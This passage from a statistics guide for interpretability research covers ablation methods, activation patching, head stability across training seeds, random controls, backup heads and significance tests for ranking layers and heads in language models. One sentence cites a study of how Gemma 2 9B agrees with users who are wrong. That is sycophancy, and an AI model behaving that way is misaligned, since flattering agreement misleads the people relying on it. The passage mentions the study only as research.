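| Resample | its output on a random other prompt | How much harm does an output from the wrong prompt do? |
| Counterfactual | its output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names | How much does the model need the information that differs between the two prompts? |
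| Noise | its own output plus random noise | How sensitive is the rest of the model to errors in this output? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least harm | How well can the rest of the model do without the component's information? |

A constructed example shows how two layers can swap ranks when the ablation method changes. Suppose each layer outputs a single number, with mean *m* and variance *v* over the prompts, and the loss is the squared difference between this number and its replacement. The average effect is *m*² + *v* for zero ablation, *v* for mean ablation, and 2*v* for resample ablation. Adding noise of variance τ² has an average effect of τ² for every layer.

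| | *m* | *v* | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Layer 8 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

These are population values, so they have no sampling error. Layer 7 leads under zero ablation because its output is far from zero on average, and layer 8 leads under the other three methods because its output varies more. With noise of the same size, the two layers tie exactly.

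Zero and mean ablation can also rank layers differently when the metric is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb. For example, a model might be tested on subject-verb agreement with 75% plural subjects, where each layer adds directly to the preference for a plural verb. Layer 7 adds 0.40 on every prompt, plus 0.32 if the subject is plural and minus 0.32 if it is singular. Layer 8 adds 0.04 on every prompt, plus 0.48 for plural subjects and minus 0.48 for singular ones. Zero ablation lowers the average logit difference by 0.52 for layer 7 and 0.50 for layer 8, while mean ablation lowers it by 0.24 for layer 7 and 0.36 for layer 8.

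Layer 7 leads under zero ablation only because it always favours plural verbs and most of the subjects are plural. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, both methods would give 0.32 for layer 7 and 0.48 for layer 8. When zero and mean ablation disagree, researchers should therefore check whether one answer is more common in the prompts.

### Corruption methods, metrics and windows

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used activation patching, which restores clean activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. Researchers can corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key words, or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

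Researchers tested GPT-2 XL's factual recall on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence that facts are stored in the early and middle MLP blocks. With word swaps, the peak no longer stood out on any metric they used. When they varied the number of blocks restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word swaps sometimes produced more concentrated effects than noise did.

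The other main experiment looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. An earlier study had found the circuit by more detailed methods, and its list of heads serves as a reference. When the effect was measured by the change in probability, the detections in five main classes of heads were as follows.

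| Class of heads | Word swaps | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but at most four heads were found by both. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, because a head just above it under one method can easily fall just below it under the other. The threshold is also based on how a head compares with the other heads, and does not account for the uncertainty from sampling 500 prompts.

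One result is harder to explain as a borderline case. With noise and the probability metric, head 10 of layer 0 appeared to hurt the model, although the earlier study found that it helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. Word swaps never produced this result. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and a head in the first layer receives the noisy embeddings directly. They call their evidence tentative but recommend word swaps for this reason.

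They also recommend the logit difference over probability, because probability can miss components that lower the model's performance. On a corrupted prompt, the probability of the right answer may already be close to zero, so restoring a harmful component can hardly lower it further. With word swaps, the logit difference detected both negative name movers, but probability detected only one.

Restoring several layers together produced more pronounced peaks than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. Restoring a window of layers also makes near ties more likely, because two neighbouring windows of five layers share four of them and will usually have similar effects. The window with the largest effect therefore identifies a region of the network better than it identifies a single layer.

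### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The rest of the model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needs the component's information, so a measure of importance should minimize spoofing.

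Optimal ablation does this by replacing the component's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*(*x*; *a*) is the prediction with the component's output set to *a*, and the loss measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

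No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a smaller average effect. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw. Every constant gives an expected loss at least as large as *a*\* does, so the average over random draws is at least as large too. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information as replacement with *a*\*, so any extra harm they cause must be spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation because its replacement still depends on the prompt.

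Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random ones.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
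| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, spoofing accounted for about 90% of the measured effect of zero ablation. The shares for mean and resample ablation suggest that resampling did roughly twice as much harm as using the mean, as in the squared-loss example. However, the mean was the best constant in that example but far from the best in GPT-2 small.

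A ranking can correlate highly with counterfactual ablation and still be wrong. Li and Janson themselves argue that optimal ablation may measure the effect of deletion better than counterfactual ablation does. The correlation also covers all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it is weak evidence of which one ranks first.

Optimal ablation also introduces its own errors, which can affect a near tie. If gradient descent stops too early for one component, that component looks too important. If the researcher finds the constant and measures the effect on the same few prompts, the constant overfits those prompts and the measured effect is too small. Using separate prompts for the two steps avoids this overfitting problem.

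The loss also differs from the logit difference in that it counts any change from the intact model's prediction as harm, so a component that makes the model worse at the task can rank near the top. Ablating the same component would increase the logit difference, so it would rank near the bottom by that measure.

### Zero against mean ablation in newer models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their main experiments with both zero and mean ablation. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks by gradient score. The heads and blocks selected on at least half the prompts formed the task's circuit.

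They then ablated each circuit as a whole and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 other prompts, for the circuit's own task and for the other five. Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one scoring method and 0.80 with another.

This is good evidence that their broad conclusions do not depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation, but much weaker evidence about close rankings. Suppose the drops under the two methods are jointly normal, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.97. If one circuit leads another by a full standard deviation under zero ablation, the order reverses under mean ablation about once in 400 cases, but if it leads by a tenth of a standard deviation, the order reverses 39% of the time. Pooling models and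 tasks with very different drops also tends to raise the correlation, and it was measured on whole circuits, so it may be lower for single components.

The specificity gap is the drop from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG, the average gap was close to zero in every model.

| Model | Zero ablation (points) | Mean ablation (points) |
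|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Qwen has the largest gap under zero ablation and the smallest under mean ablation, while Llama 3.2 3B goes from the smallest to the largest. Accuracy over 1,200 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so sampling noise may explain part of the reversal. Li and Subramani treat the correlation between such small gaps as uninformative, and the same reasoning applies to the order of the models.

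The small gaps also limit what we can conclude when a component ranks first. For a given task, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating its own, because the circuits shared many MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A component can therefore rank first on a task because the model needs it for nearly everything.

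Neuron circuits had specificity gaps of 27 to 29 points under zero ablation, but the neurons in them varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's top heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% of its top neurons. The scoring method also mattered. Two gradient methods produced circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23.

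### Random lesions

Some studies damage a random subset of units in a layer, so the result also depends on which units the random seed selects. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text. They asked it to name pictures and compared its errors with those of people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In each condition, they damaged between 10% and 100% of the units in one of 40 layers.

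A preliminary comparison with 81 patients measured how many had error patterns that the damaged model could reproduce in at least six of seven categories. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, describes how much this count varied between seeds.

| Damage to the selected units | Seeds | Coefficient of variation | Patients matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the weights | 10 | 5.3% | 74 to 81 |
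| "Ablation" (weights removed) | 6 | 9.5% | 60 to 76 |
| "Zero" (weights replaced with zeros) | 9 | 23.6% | 48 to 81 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that under noise it matters little which units a seed selects, while under zeroing some subsets are critical and others redundant. This is plausible, but the middle row calls for caution. They describe both removing weights and replacing them with zeros as silencing the units completely, yet the two coefficients differ by a factor of 2.5. Either the procedures differed in some other way, or six and nine seeds are too few to measure the variation well. Their reported means and standard deviations also imply a coefficient of 19% for zeroing instead of 23.6%, although the order of the methods stays the same.

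The count does not rank layers, and because it takes the best match for each patient over thousands of settings, it can hide large changes in any one setting. Ablation studies should therefore repeat random lesions with several seeds and include the spread between seeds in the standard error of the gap. Large differences between layers will still be clear. In the main experiment, with noise and 50 seeds, average naming accuracy was 20.2% after damage to the first layer and 71.9% after damage to the last.

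### When two methods break a tie in opposite ways

Suppose layer 7 leads layer 8 by 0.02 under zero ablation and trails it by 0.03 under mean ablation, on the same 200 prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the layers, each gap has a standard error of 0.028. Neither gap is significant, so the two results do not yet contradict each other, and neither establishes which layer ranks first.

The researcher can still test whether the ablation method changes the gap. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the paired difference under mean ablation from the one under zero ablation, then averages the results across prompts and divides that average by its standard error. If the paired differences under the two methods have a correlation of 0.8, the change of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.018 and is significant. The researcher then knows that the method affects the comparison, but still doesn't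 know which layer is ahead under either method.

If the gap between layers 7 and 8 is significant under both methods but has opposite signs, layer 7 matters more for the question one method answers and layer 8 for the other, so neither ranking needs correcting. Averaging the two effects would answer neither question, and the result would depend on the methods' scales, since zero ablation usually has larger effects. A researcher who chose one method in advance for a stated reason can report its top-ranked layer as the main result, but should name the method in the claim and report the other method's result beside it.

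A researcher can claim that layer 7 is first "whatever the method" only if it passes the test under every method the claim covers. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level because layer 7 has to pass all of them, as in the test against the runner-up. Picking whichever method gives a significant winner can double the error rate. If no layer passes under both methods, the researcher can report the union of the two 95% confidence sets, which contains both methods' top layers at least 90% of the time.

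### Which parts correspond in two training runs

A researcher can still match layers by number after retraining the model, because the layers have a fixed order. Layer 7 always receives input processed by the first six layers and passes its output to the layers after it.

Heads within a layer have no such order. An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, and the sum is the same in any order. The heads usually start with weights drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to take on any given role during training, and which one does depends on the random seed.

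Averaging ranks by head number across runs is therefore meaningless. In a layer with 12 heads, every head number has an expected rank of 6.5 within the layer, even if each run has one head with a much larger effect than the others. The same is true of neurons within an MLP block.

Researchers have to match heads by what they do before averaging results. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how strongly each head attends from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, a score that can be computed in any run. In the main version of the smallest model, head 2 of layer 3 had the highest score at the end of training, 0.76, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

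Pythia's developers also released nine more training runs of this model with different seeds, and Rivière and Trott used all nine to repeat their analysis of how the behaviour develops. The label "head 2 of layer 3" is meaningful only in the main run, so a comparison across runs has to test whether a head with this function ranks first.

A functional score can also group heads that score alike but do different things. In Rivière and Trott's examples, the informative word comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would also score well. When they put other words in between or used a verb as the informative word, the heads in the smallest model were only partly robust, while several in a larger model were more robust.

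A researcher must match heads across runs without using their ablation effects. If the head with the largest effect in one run is paired with the head with the largest effect in another, the runs will agree on the top-ranked head by construction. The researcher should leave heads without a convincing match unmatched and report how many there are.

### How stable attention heads are across runs

In the largest of these retraining studies, Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models of 26 kinds. Each kind had 50 copies that differed only in their seed, except two versions of GPT-2 small, which had five each.

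For head *i* in a reference copy and head *j* in the same layer of another copy, they averaged the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns over 100 prompts. The stability of head *i* is the similarity of its best match, averaged over the other *N* − 1 copies:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{j}\ \bar s_{ij}^{(n)}.$$

The drop to about 0.70 in the fifth layer of an eight-layer model, mentioned in the first section, was part of a general pattern. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Deeper models had a larger difference between their most and least stable layers, and longer prompts lowered the scores.

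Bali and colleagues also allowed heads to match across layers. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, but many in the middle of the network matched best with heads in neighbouring layers. A similar shift could affect layer rankings. If layer 7 ranks first in one copy and layer 8 in another, both copies may perform the same function by the same mechanism, one layer apart.

The scores are probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates favours chance matches and several heads may match the same one. Heads within the first and last layers also resembled each other more than heads within the middle layers did, so almost any candidate in those outer layers may match fairly well. The scores could therefore dip in the middle partly because the heads there are more distinctive.

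Stability depended on the optimiser used in training. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights, which help to determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. They therefore replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, with little change in how well the models predicted text. The gains were small in two- and four-layer models with MLP blocks.

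They also zeroed each head in a reference copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. The most important heads may therefore be the hardest to find again in another copy. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which suggests that rankings of whole layers might also be more stable, but the study did not compare ablation rankings between copies.

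### How many training runs it takes

Suppose a researcher trains five copies of the 12-layer model, and layer 7 has a larger effect than layer 8 in all five. If each layer were equally likely to lead in any run, the chance of five results in the same direction would be

$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

This is the two-sided sign test, and even perfect agreement in five runs does not reach the 5% level.

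| Runs | Runs in which the same layer leads | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 |

If the researcher chose layer 7 because it led in the first run, that run cannot count as evidence. It does fix the direction of the test, so the other four runs can be tested one-sided. The p-value is (1/2)⁴, again 0.0625.

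Comparing the result with pure chance among all 12 layers gives a far smaller probability. If every layer were equally likely to rank first, the same one would do so in all five runs in about one of every 20,700 studies. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the layers differ, which nobody doubted, and leaves open whether layer 7 is more important than layer 8.

A paired t-test can do better with five runs because it uses the sizes of the gaps, not only their signs. Gaps of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 have an average of 0.024 and a standard error of 0.005, which gives a p-value just under 0.01. The test assumes that gaps are roughly normal across runs, and five values are too few to confirm this.

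When the gap varies more from run to run, five runs are far too few. If the gap averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, layer 7 leads in 66% of runs, and it leads in all five only 12% of the time. The second section's formula for the number of prompts also works for runs, and gives about 50 runs for 80% power.

These calculations treat the gap in each run as known exactly. In practice, researchers usually test every copy on the same prompts, and an unusual sample can then favour layer 7 in all of them. With *R* runs and *n* prompts, the variance of the average gap is

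$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{Rn}.$$

The first term comes from differences between runs that affect all prompts, the second from differences between prompts that affect all runs, and the third from everything else. If their standard deviations are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, then five runs and 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.029. Using 20,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.022, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the first term. Using 50 runs with the original 200 prompts lowers it to 0.016, and most of the remaining error comes from differences between prompts.

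### Which claims need retraining

A claim about one released model can be tested without retraining, since the model's weights are fixed, but a claim about an architecture requires several training runs, because a single model is a sample of one. "Layer 7 matters most in 12-layer models of this kind" could mean that layer 7 has the highest average importance across training runs or that it ranks first most often, and the researcher should say which. The two can differ because a layer that leads by a little in most runs and trails badly in a few may rank first most often and still have a lower average than another layer.

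The training runs also have to vary everything the claim generalises over. Models that differ only in their random seed support a claim about only one architecture, dataset and set of training settings. The effect of AdamW shows that the settings can matter even when performance hardly changes, so a claim about all 12-layer transformers would also need runs with different optimisers and data. Such runs are usually too expensive for large models, but researchers can use a family with published extra runs, such as Pythia, or limit the claim to the model they tested.

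## Follow-up experiments that test a top rank

A researcher with only one trained model can still test a top rank through further experiments, such as measuring the leading components again on new prompts, comparing them with random components, or ablating them together.

### Ranking on some prompts and measuring on others

New prompts correct the winner's curse, and they can also test the top rank if the researcher measures the runner-up on them. In the 12-layer example, the researcher would ablate layers 7 and 8 on 200 new prompts and test the average paired difference. A one-sided test is enough because the first sample has already fixed the direction.

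If the true gap is 0.02, this test detects it 17% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 72% of the time at 0.95. To reach 80% power, it needs about 2,470 new prompts at the lower correlation and 247 at the higher one. Running the test is better than only checking whether the same layer ranks first again, because two tied layers would keep their order half the time.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used separate questions for ranking and measuring. They studied Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. When they moved every name onto another option's description, the model often chose the option with the right name and the wrong description, a mistake they call the name shortcut.

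One study ranked all 448 attention heads of a fine-tuned Laya on 80 questions about company departments and article topics. It scored each head by how much ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the right description. It then ablated the highest-ranked heads on 160 questions about hardware failures and sentiment, and counted how often the model took the shortcut.

| Heads ablated | Highest-ranked heads | Random heads (average of five sets) |
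|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% |

The ranking as a whole carried over to the new questions. Ablating the ten highest-ranked heads reduced the shortcut, and ablating the ten lowest-ranked heads increased it to 82.5%. The results for 40 and 80 heads are harder to interpret, because accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 74.7% and 41.9%, respectively.

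The evidence for the first-ranked head is much weaker. Ablating it reduced the shortcut by 4.4 points, a net change of seven questions out of 160. The significance of that change depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Seven changes in the same direction would give a two-sided p-value of 0.016, but ten in one direction and three in the other would give 0.09. Ablating the top three heads reduced the shortcut no more than ablating three random ones. The comparison also does not include ablating the second-ranked head alone, so it cannot show which of the top two matters more.

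This model may have no head that stands out, since the ten heads with the largest effects accounted for only 29% of the summed positive effects. When Khan and colleagues instead blocked attention from each option's marker to its own name in every head of four middle layers, the shortcut fell to 19.4%.

One follow-up experiment tested the ranking of heads on new kinds of question, which is stricter than testing it on new questions of the same kind. But if the top head fails this test, it may have ranked first by chance, or it may matter only for the original kind of question. Also testing the ranking on held-back questions of the original kind would distinguish these explanations.

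*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) shows that changing a prompt can affect which attention head ranks first more than it affects which heads are in the top group. The study ranks the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B, a language model, by their effect on the model's choice of each code's first letter as it assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. When Saha Roy replaced the full list of 5,651 codes in the prompt with a shortlist, 31 of the top 40 heads remained in the top 40, but the head that had ranked first dropped out of the top eight.

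### Comparing the leader with random components

"A ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top," Saha Roy writes. As a control, the study applied the same measurements at points in ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, and treated a random letter as the choice. At these points, 309 heads had significantly positive effects and 282 had significantly negative ones.

Together, these are 37% of all heads. The significance test should keep false discoveries to about 5% of the findings, so most of these effects are probably real, but they have nothing to do with choosing a code. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at the neutral points from its effect at real choices before ranking the heads. When Saha Roy applied the same subtraction to two halves of the neutral points, no head was significant.

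The next check was to ablate random sets with the same number of heads. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the first letter each ablation removed. A figure above 100% means the model no longer prefers the original letter, and a negative figure means the preference grew stronger.

| Heads ablated | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 0% | −15% |
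| 8 | 62% | 0% | −36% |
| 40 | 124% | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 160% | 9% | 157% |

The highest-ranked heads clearly matter more than random ones. The lowest-ranked heads are a poor substitute for a random control, as the last column shows. Ablating a few of them strengthened the original choice, but ablating 100 did almost as much damage as ablating the top 100. Saha Roy explains that the larger sets include heads with strong general effects.

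Another experiment did separate the two groups. Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary and measured how much of the original choice returned. The top 100 heads restored 96% of it, while the lowest 100 moved the model further from it. On new legal documents and programming tasks, heads ranked on earlier data also restored more of the model's choices than random heads did.

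These random sets match the top heads in number. None of the top 40 heads for the first letter are in the first 12 layers, and 24 of them are in layers 24 to 31, so random heads from the whole network would also differ from them in depth. A stricter control draws as many random heads from each layer as the top 40 have in that layer.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses this stricter control. Xu used where heads attend to select those that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B ... A" the model predicts "B". The language model Pythia 1B has low accuracy on this task, and ablating three such heads reduced it from 4.05% to 0.25%. Accuracy was 4.40% after ablating three random heads from the same layers.

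But a single random draw can be misleading. For a larger set of 11 heads in the same model, the first random draw raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu repeated the control with eight more random seeds on this model and two others of similar active size.

| Model | No ablation | First draw | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
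| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

Xu found no consistent explanation for the large increase and recommends at least five draws when random ablation has a large effect or an effect with an unexpected sign. Xu considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. We think one draw is too few even then, because a researcher cannot tell from a single draw whether it is typical. One of the Pythia draws left accuracy at only 0.65%, and on its own it would have made random heads look almost as important as the selected ones.

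The number of random sets drawn also limits how small the p-value can be. If a set of heads has a larger effect than all *R* random sets, its p-value is 1/(*R* + 1), the smallest possible. With five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 0.17, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.

A random control can also show that a ranking measures the wrong thing. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes, not by ablation. He then ablated heads and scored how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when another gene is suppressed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

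The intact model scored 0.704. Ablating the top 20 heads gave 0.703 and the top 50 gave 0.701, and neither drop was significant. Ablating 20 random heads gave 0.697, a small but highly significant drop. A head's success at recovering known links was therefore a poor guide to whether this prediction depended on it. The result is weaker evidence that random heads matter more in general, because ablating a different random 20 might have lowered the score less.

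Showing that the top-ranked component has a larger effect than random components does not show that it has a larger effect than the second-ranked one. On the prompts used for ranking, the top-ranked component has the largest measured effect by construction, even if all the components have the same true effect.

Using new prompts removes this bias but does not establish the order of the layers. Suppose the true effects are 0.52 for layer 7, 0.50 for layer 8, 0.41 for layer 3 and 0.10 for each of the other nine. Layer 7 exceeds the average of the other layers by 0.36, and layer 8 by 0.33. With 200 new prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between layers, these differences are 17 and 16 standard errors, so a random control would support both layers about equally strongly.

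### Backups that hide each other

Ablating one component at a time can hide the importance of a component that has a backup. Suppose a model has three heads and a logit difference of 3.0. Head C contributes 0.5, and either head A or head B alone can supply the remaining 2.5.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | |
| A | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
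| A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 3.0 |

Single ablations rank C first and make A and B look useless, although A and B together supply most of the logit difference. Using more prompts would make this ranking more precise but would not correct it.

Self-repair is this tendency of other components to make up for an ablated one. The compensation is often partial, so the measured effect is too small but not zero. Even a small difference in self-repair can reverse the order of two nearly tied layers. Suppose later layers make up for 5% of the loss of layer 7 and 10% of the loss of layer 8. Without self-repair, their measured effects of 0.52 and 0.50 would be 0.547 and 0.556, and layer 8 would rank first.

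The original ranking is still correct as a ranking of how much damage each ablation does, since the compensation is part of the ablation's effect. But it can differ from a ranking of how much each layer contributes in the intact model.

A well-known case comes from GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the apple. Three name-mover heads help write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three only lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads take over, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

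The method in the paper looks for components whose effect grows once others are gone. The researcher first chooses a set *S* of components to remove, such as the three name movers, and then ablates every other head twice, once with *S* in place and once without it. If *z* stands for the model's logits and its subscript for the ablated components, head *u* receives the score

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}).$$

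The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. For a head that always matters, both terms are large, so its score can be close to zero. For a backup head, the first term is large and the second is small.

The researchers tested how well this score separates the eight backups from the other 133 candidate heads by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. This probability was 0.941 to 0.974 across four ablation methods, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for single ablation. A high probability does not guarantee a reliable top rank, because non-backups far outnumber backups. In the main test, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were backups.

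The result also depends on removing the name movers first. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead gave an average of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The researchers ran 12 more tests with several types of head and used separate prompts to measure how much each head repaired the damage. The score and the measured repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

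### Ablating the two leaders together

The same idea can help explain a near tie. A researcher who has already ablated layers 7 and 8 separately needs one more ablated run per prompt, with both layers removed. For components A and B, the interaction on a prompt is

$$I(x) = m_{\setminus A}(x) + m_{\setminus B}(x) - m(x) - m_{\setminus AB}(x),$$

where the last term is the metric with both components ablated. Its average is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. The researcher can test it like a paired difference, by dividing the average by its standard error.

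The separate effects of layers 7 and 8 add up to 1.02. The joint effect could be equal to this sum, larger or smaller.

| Joint effect | Interaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | The layers contribute independently. |
| 1.80 | 0.78 | Each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other. |
| 0.55 | −0.47 | The layers depend on each other, for example because layer 8 uses what layer 7 wrote. |

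The interaction does not show which layer is the backup, because removing layer 7 increases layer 8's effect by the same amount as removing layer 8 increases layer 7's. To identify the backup, the researcher has to look at what each layer does in the intact model and how that changes when the other layer is removed, as with the direct contributions of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The measured interaction between heads also depends on the metric. Suppose two independent heads each contribute 0.6 to a logit difference of 1.0. Ablating either one leaves 0.4, and the model still answers correctly. Ablating both leaves −0.2, and the model answers incorrectly. The interaction is zero when measured by logit difference, but the heads look like perfect backups for each other when measured by accuracy.

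This ambiguity affects one of Xu's experiments, on a small model trained to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Ablating four heads together reduced accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while ablating them one at a time left it between 0.596 and 0.831. The joint drop is 1.9 times the sum of the separate drops. Ablating four other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 0.847, so the selected heads clearly matter as a group. They may compensate for one another, or each may contribute separately to the model's lead for the right word, with accuracy falling sharply once enough heads are removed to eliminate that lead. Measuring the interaction on the logit difference would help distinguish these explanations.

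Researchers also use different words for the same patterns. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied how the language model Gemma 2 9B agrees with users who are wrong. They call two heads synergistic when ablating both does much more damage than ablating either one, and redundant when the second ablation adds little. By this usage, heads A and B in the example above are synergistic, although each can compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating two independent heads of equal importance would also do about twice as much damage as ablating either one. Readers should therefore compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, which requires all three numbers.

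The number of pairs to test grows quickly, from 66 for 12 layers to 10,296 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If three heads can each do the same job alone, the model loses that ability only when all three are removed. Removing any two leaves one to do the job, so every pairwise interaction between them is zero.

### When "most important" has no single answer

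In the example with heads A, B and C, which head is most important depends on how many heads the researcher removes. C is the most damaging single head to remove, but A and B are the most damaging pair. If only one head stays, keeping A or B preserves a logit difference of 2.5, while keeping C preserves 0.5. A and B are exactly tied in all of these comparisons, and more experiments of this kind will not separate them.

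The measured effects also depend on the order of removal. If the researcher removes A first and B second, A has an effect of 0 and B has an effect of 2.5. If the researcher removes B first, the two values swap.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out a joint effect by averaging over all possible orders. Let *e*(*T*) be the effect of ablating a set *T* of components. With *k* components, the Shapley value of component *j* is

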